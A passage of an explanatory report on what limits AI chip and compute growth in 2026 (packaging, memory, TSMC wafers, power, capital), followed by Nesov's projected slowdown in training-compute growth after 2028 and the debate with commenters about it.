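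Epoch AI found that packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging quickly, and the four designers' share of it fell to between 80 and 85 percent. Memory became scarcer over the same period because Nvidia and Google moved to chips that carry much more of it. US export controls had closed off demand from China, where Samsung alone shipped about 7 million memory stacks in December 2024, but the four designers still used nearly the whole memory supply in the second half of 2025.

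### What limits it in late 2026

Packaging capacity is catching up with demand. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites TrendForce's projection that the packaging shortfall will narrow from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year. TSMC would then be able to package 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, compared with 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. This roughly 1.9-fold increase is close to the doubling Dean assumed before subtracting for difficulty.

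Memory is now the input in shortest supply. All three makers have sold their supply, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest maker. La Opinión's *La inteligencia artificial se quedó sin fábrica* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in September that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026.

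Logic wafers have become scarce sooner than Dean expected. *Sold Out* (2026), a newsletter article from July, reports that customers had booked all of TSMC's 3 nm production for 2026. Dean had counted the 5 nm and 3 nm processes as one pool, but a chip designed for one cannot simply move to the other. Rubin needs 3 nm wafers at the same time as phone and PC makers.

TSMC is adding capacity, but new factories take years to build. It expects output of its 2 nm family to more than double in 2027, and an additional 3 nm factory in Tainan will start production in the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm is faster, and Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that the company plans to do this. Expensive memory may also free some wafers by making phones and PCs harder to sell. TSMC's chief executive, C.C.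 Wei, said in October that rising component prices were hurting price-sensitive markets.

AI chips can keep taking wafers from other products for a few more years. If their silicon area grows 1.65-fold a year from a 12 percent share of advanced wafers, and the supply of those wafers grows by Dean's 15 percent a year, their share reaches about 25 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2029. On these assumptions, the four designers would use every advanced wafer in about 2031. Growth in their output would slow well before then, because other customers would bid more for the remaining wafers. The designers would reach the limit sooner on the newest processes than across all advanced wafers.

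Reports conflict on whether electricity is holding back data centers. In April 2026, TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* relayed a Bloomberg report that builders had started only 5 of the 12 to 16 gigawatts planned for the year. Power was one cause, along with missing equipment and local opposition. A few weeks later, Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* quoted Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis, who said there were too few chips to fill the data centers under construction. 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reported that TSMC sent teams to the United States to inspect sites and their power supply, and that Wei said the cloud companies were ready. TSMC has an interest in saying so, since it is spending $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, mostly on new capacity.

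A rough calculation suggests that power will be tight even if chips are scarcer. The 33 million H100-equivalents that might be added in 2026 would need 23 gigawatts at Dean's 700 watts each, or 36 gigawatts at the 1,100 watts calculated from Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI (1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents). Since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States, and that share of the new chips would need 17 to 26 gigawatts, more than all the capacity planned there for the year. Either many chips will sit unused until there is a place to run them, or the tally of planned sites leaves out a lot of capacity.

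The rise in rents during 2026 does not show which limit matters most, because rents rise whenever computing is scarce, whatever the reason. Most likely, memory limits the world's total computing power, while electricity limits particular companies at particular sites. An operator short of electricity would pay for the extra work per watt that N2 gives, even though the smaller transistors do not relieve the memory shortage.

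Money is a looser limit, but it is tightening. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow the difference for a time, and by May, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had already raised more than $100 billion in debt that year.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

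Spending cannot keep growing at its recent pace, and *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) works out what happens when it stops doing so. It compares the systems that trained, or will train, the leading models of each period.

| Year | Chips in the training system | Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4 billion to $5 billion |
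| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026 speed grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Cost grew about 2.35-fold a year, and better price-performance accounted for the remaining 1.4-fold or so. At that pace a system would cost $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks no company will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending then stays flat, speed can grow only through better price-performance. Speed grows 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, but at 1.4-fold a year the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050.

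In a reply, one commenter accepted the slowdown but expected it to affect AI progress only in about 2031 or 2032, because researchers need time to make full use of larger systems. The commenter also expected a shortage of chip factories in about 2028 whether or not investors kept paying, and thought falling Nvidia margins could cut the cost of a data center by 30 to 60 percent.

Another commenter, who used the same rates as Dean's forecast, proposed starting from supply:

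training computation = FLOP/s per unit of area × area of chips produced × share of chips in the training run × training time

For the years to 2027 this gives 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.4-fold a year, nearly the same as Nesov's 3.55. The factor of 1.5 is the yearly growth in the share of the world's chips that one leading company uses. That growth has to end because the share can't exceed 100%. The commenter expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year afterwards and speed per unit of area 1.2-fold, which makes 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4. The commenter suspected that Nesov had left out the fall in profit margins once spending leveled off.

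Nesov answered that profit margins matter less than they seem to. A system of 100,000 H100s costs about $49,000 per chip with everything included, and even if 90 percent of the price of the servers were profit, removing it would save at most about 60 percent. With growth of 1.4-fold a year, this one-time saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three. If it came before 2030, it would also sharpen the contrast between the fast and slow years by speeding up only the fast ones. Nesov later allowed spending to grow by about 10 percent a year after 2028, which brought the two estimates together at roughly 1.55-fold a year and moved the second 2,000-fold gain to about 2045.

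Whether hardware can improve that fast depends partly on further shrinks. The commenter attributed the 1.35-fold gain per unit of area mostly to a 1.25-fold annual gain in density, and the rest to a 1.1-fold gain from chip design. TSMC's plans imply much slower density growth, about 1.44-fold from N3 in 2022 to A14 in 2028, or 6 percent a year. With the same gain from design, speed per unit of area would grow by about 17 percent a year, slightly below the 20 percent in the commenter's long-run estimate. Over the same period, the power needed for a given amount of computing falls by a little more than half, which raises speed per watt by up to 14 percent a year. These shrinks would therefore help about twice as much if electricity, rather than wafers, limited computing power.

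A further objection was that chip research depends on sales. If spending on AI chips stops growing, the budgets for developing new processes may stop growing too, and hardware could improve more slowly than any past trend suggests. Nesov treated the historical rate as a starting point, not a prediction, and agreed that the slowdown would be worse if the rate fell.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from the leading companies' share of AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year from perhaps $1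 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

In 2026 Nesov described a more gradual slowdown. According to Nesov's notes from that year, the largest models have about 10 trillion weights and are trained with about 10²⁷ operations on 300 megawatts of computing capacity. Models of 2031 might use 2 × 10²⁹ operations on 10 gigawatts. Training computation would then grow 200-fold in five years, or 2.9-fold a year. Power would grow 33-fold, so the work done per watt would have to rise sixfold, or 43 percent a year. On TSMC's plans, smaller transistors would raise it by at most about 14 percent a year, so most of the gain would have to come from better chip design, shorter number formats and longer training runs.
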